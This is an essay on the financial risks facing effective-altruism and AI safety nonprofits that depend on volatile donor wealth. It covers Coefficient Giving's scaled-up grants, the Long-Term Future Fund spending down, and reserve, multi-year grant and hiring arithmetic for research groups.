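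Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna are spending faster partly because they expect others to follow. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving said that the available assets of their foundation, Good Ventures, had risen by roughly 50 per cent in two years and that the foundation wanted to speed up its giving. At the time, Coefficient planned to give $175 million to GiveWell's recommended health programmes in 2026. Seven months later it made a one-off increase to $1 billion, nearly as much as it had committed to them over the previous decade.

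Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) explains the increase with the same smoothing argument, that donors with cash should spend ahead of donors who cannot yet sell their assets, so that total spending rises gradually. Coefficient halved the standard for its health grants, so a dollar now has to do as much good as $1,000, rather than $2,000, given to someone who earns $50,000 a year.

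Coefficient warned that the future money depended on "some extremely volatile assets" and might never arrive. Coefficient Giving's *We're Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) treats the forecast as the product of the value of those assets, the share that goes to charity soon, and the share of that giving that goes to global health. If all three were half of what was expected, the total would be an eighth of the forecast.

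It also judged that future funding was as likely to be much larger than expected as to be low or zero. The risk of a shortfall still matters more, because a dollar does more good in a lean year than in a rich one. The health programmes would bear much of the harm from a shortfall. GiveWell's *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026) reports $418 million of grants in 2025 and forecasts about $1 billion in 2026. If Coefficient went back to $175 million and nobody made up the difference, GiveWell would have $825 million a year less to allocate, though it could soften the drop by spreading the 2026 money over several years.

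Coefficient is taking a similar risk in AI safety. It made most of its $20 million-plus grants for global catastrophic risks in 2026, including $160 million for Resolution, a new alignment organisation led by Geoffrey Irving. Its Project Tailwind offers founders of new safety groups from $200,000 to more than $200 million, according to Manifund. If Anthropic money comes late, these groups will all need renewals from the same donor at about the same time.

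The Long-Term Future Fund is spending down for other reasons. *Closing the LTFF, Spending Down Funds, and a New AI Fund* says the managers had work they thought more valuable, and found that unusual grants created legal trouble for the fund's parent charity. They felt bound to use the remaining $3.7 million as its donors had intended. About $2.8 million will go to existing applicants and similar projects, and $0.9 million will start a successor, the Transformative AI Fund. Using other donors' grantmaking platform let the managers finish quickly without funding weaker projects. *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund* describes the new fund as a bet that a lot of charitable money will soon arrive and that the field has too few organisations to use it.

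Some donors spend more slowly than they want to. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* says that when Coefficient hires one fewer grantmaker, millions of dollars usually sit in an account for another year. A departing manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, speaking only for himself, disagreed that evaluators' hours were the main limit. He thought the field more urgently needed to get better at noticing and acting on neglected ideas. On either view, a donor who wants to spend quickly may end up holding cash, which at least remains available after a crash.

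Jan Beckers has promised €50 million over three to seven years (*GTR Foundation*, 2026). His foundation could give €17 million in the first year and then about €5.5 million a year for six more years, cutting its annual grants by two-thirds without breaking the promise. This flexibility protects the donor in a slump but leaves grantees with the risk, unless they have signed multi-year agreements.

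### How long a research group can last

Suppose a group spends $5 million a year and one donor pays 60 per cent of it. If that donor leaves, the group has $2 million of income and loses $250,000 a month. Reserves that would cover six months of its full budget last ten months. A 25 per cent cut in spending reduces the monthly loss to about $146,000.

| Reserves when the donor leaves | No cut | 25% cut after six months | 25% cut at once |
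|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months ($2.5 million) | 10 months | 13 months | 17 months |
| 12 months ($5 million) | 20 months | 30 months | 34 months |
| 18 months ($7.5 million) | 30 months | 47 months | 51 months |

Waiting six months before cutting spending shortens survival by about four months, whatever the reserves. If salaries make up 70 per cent of the saving, three months' redundancy pay would cost about $220,000 and shorten survival by another month and a half.

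The table assumes that the other donors stay, but in a slump they would probably give less too. If they gave a fifth less, 12 months of reserves would last 18 months without a cut in spending and 28 months with a cut. Meta's shares took about two years to regain their end-2021 price, so a group with 12 months of reserves that cut spending immediately might outlast a similar slump. A group with six months of reserves would not, and would have to look for a new donor while many others were doing the same.

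Charities often aim for three to six months of reserves, which is better suited to covering a late payment than the loss of a main funder. In England and Wales, charities must explain their reserves policy in their annual reports, so donors and job applicants can check it. GiveWell has long limited any one donor to 20 per cent of its operating costs, and it gives away unrestricted money above a set level. Under that cap, the example group would lose at most $1 million a year if one donor left, and 12 months of reserves would cover that loss for five years.

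Few AI safety groups could follow GiveWell's rule. Coefficient provides more than half of the listed donor funding for 2026, so a 20 per cent cap would force many groups to refuse money they can't replace. GiveWell applies its cap only to funding for its own costs, and it relies heavily on Coefficient for the grants it directs. Cameron Meyer Shorb, who runs the Wild Animal Initiative, told the Associated Press in November 2026 that effective altruists had learned not to depend too heavily on any one funder.

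Having several donors protects a group less when their wealth is in the same assets. If five donors each paid a fifth of the example group's budget and one left, the group would lose $1 million a year, and 12 months of reserves would cover the gap for 60 months. If all five cut their giving by 34 per cent, the loss for independent groups in the scenario where AI shares halve, the group would lose $1.7 million a year and the same reserves would last 35 months. One donor with steady income from outside technology could be worth more in a slump than two more technology donors.

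### Multi-year grants

A three-year grant gives a group almost three years to prepare if the donor decides to leave in the first month, but almost no time if the donor decides in the last. With a rolling grant, the donor adds another year of funding each year, so the group always has at least two years' notice. In the example, the group would receive $6 million more after learning that the donor was leaving, and with 12 months of reserves it could last 44 months without cutting anything.

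Donors who promise future grants must keep that money out of volatile shares to be sure of paying it, so they give up possible gains. Even then, a donor may fail to pay, as the Future Fund's grantees found. Money paid in advance is safer, provided the group keeps it in cash or short-term government debt. A group that put its reserves in a technology fund could lose money just as its donors cut back.

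Multi-year grants can also raise the cost of replacing a donor. Coefficient's $68 million grant to Epoch AI averages about $23 million a year, at least 2.7 times Coefficient's average annual support over the previous four years. Epoch AI, which is roughly tripling its capacity, has longer to prepare for the end of the grant but will then need to find far more money than it used to.

### Hiring on promised money

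BlueDot Impact is growing even faster. It went from 6 to 20 staff in six months and plans to reach about 50 within a year, according to Manifund. At $300,000 a person, 50 staff would cost $15 million a year. BlueDot's three-year grant from Coefficient provides about $8.5 million a year, enough for 28 people. BlueDot says it has raised $71 million in total, so it isn't relying on that grant alone, but part of the $71 million is for grants to others.

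Expansion also shortens how long existing reserves last. Suppose the example group has $5 million in the bank and hires enough people to spend $8 million a year, because a new donor has promised $3 million. Its reserves now cover seven and a half months of spending instead of 12. If only the promised money fails to arrive, the reserves last 20 months. If the original main donor also leaves in the same slump, they last ten.

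A group can reduce this risk by hiring permanent staff only with money it has received or that a donor has promised in a signed agreement, and by using fixed-term contracts for other roles. It can also prepare to grow without adding to the payroll. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, spent part of 2026 building a supply chain for the $15 phones that recipients need to receive payments. This would help it reach more people quickly in a charitable boom, and it added few salaries that GiveDirectly would have to keep paying if no boom came. A safety group could draft research plans, build software that works for a larger team, and keep in touch with people it would like to hire.

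Large reserves also have a drawback, especially for donors who expect advanced AI soon. If every independent safety group held a year's budget in reserve, about $2.2 billion at 2026 spending would go unspent. If advanced AI had a 20 per cent chance of arriving each year, a fifth of each year's unspent reserves would be wasted on average. Donors could keep some of the reserves in a shared emergency fund, since one group may lose its donor while others keep theirs. But a slump would hit many groups at once, so the fund would have to be much larger than one meant only for isolated losses, and its donors would have to pay the cash in before prices fell.
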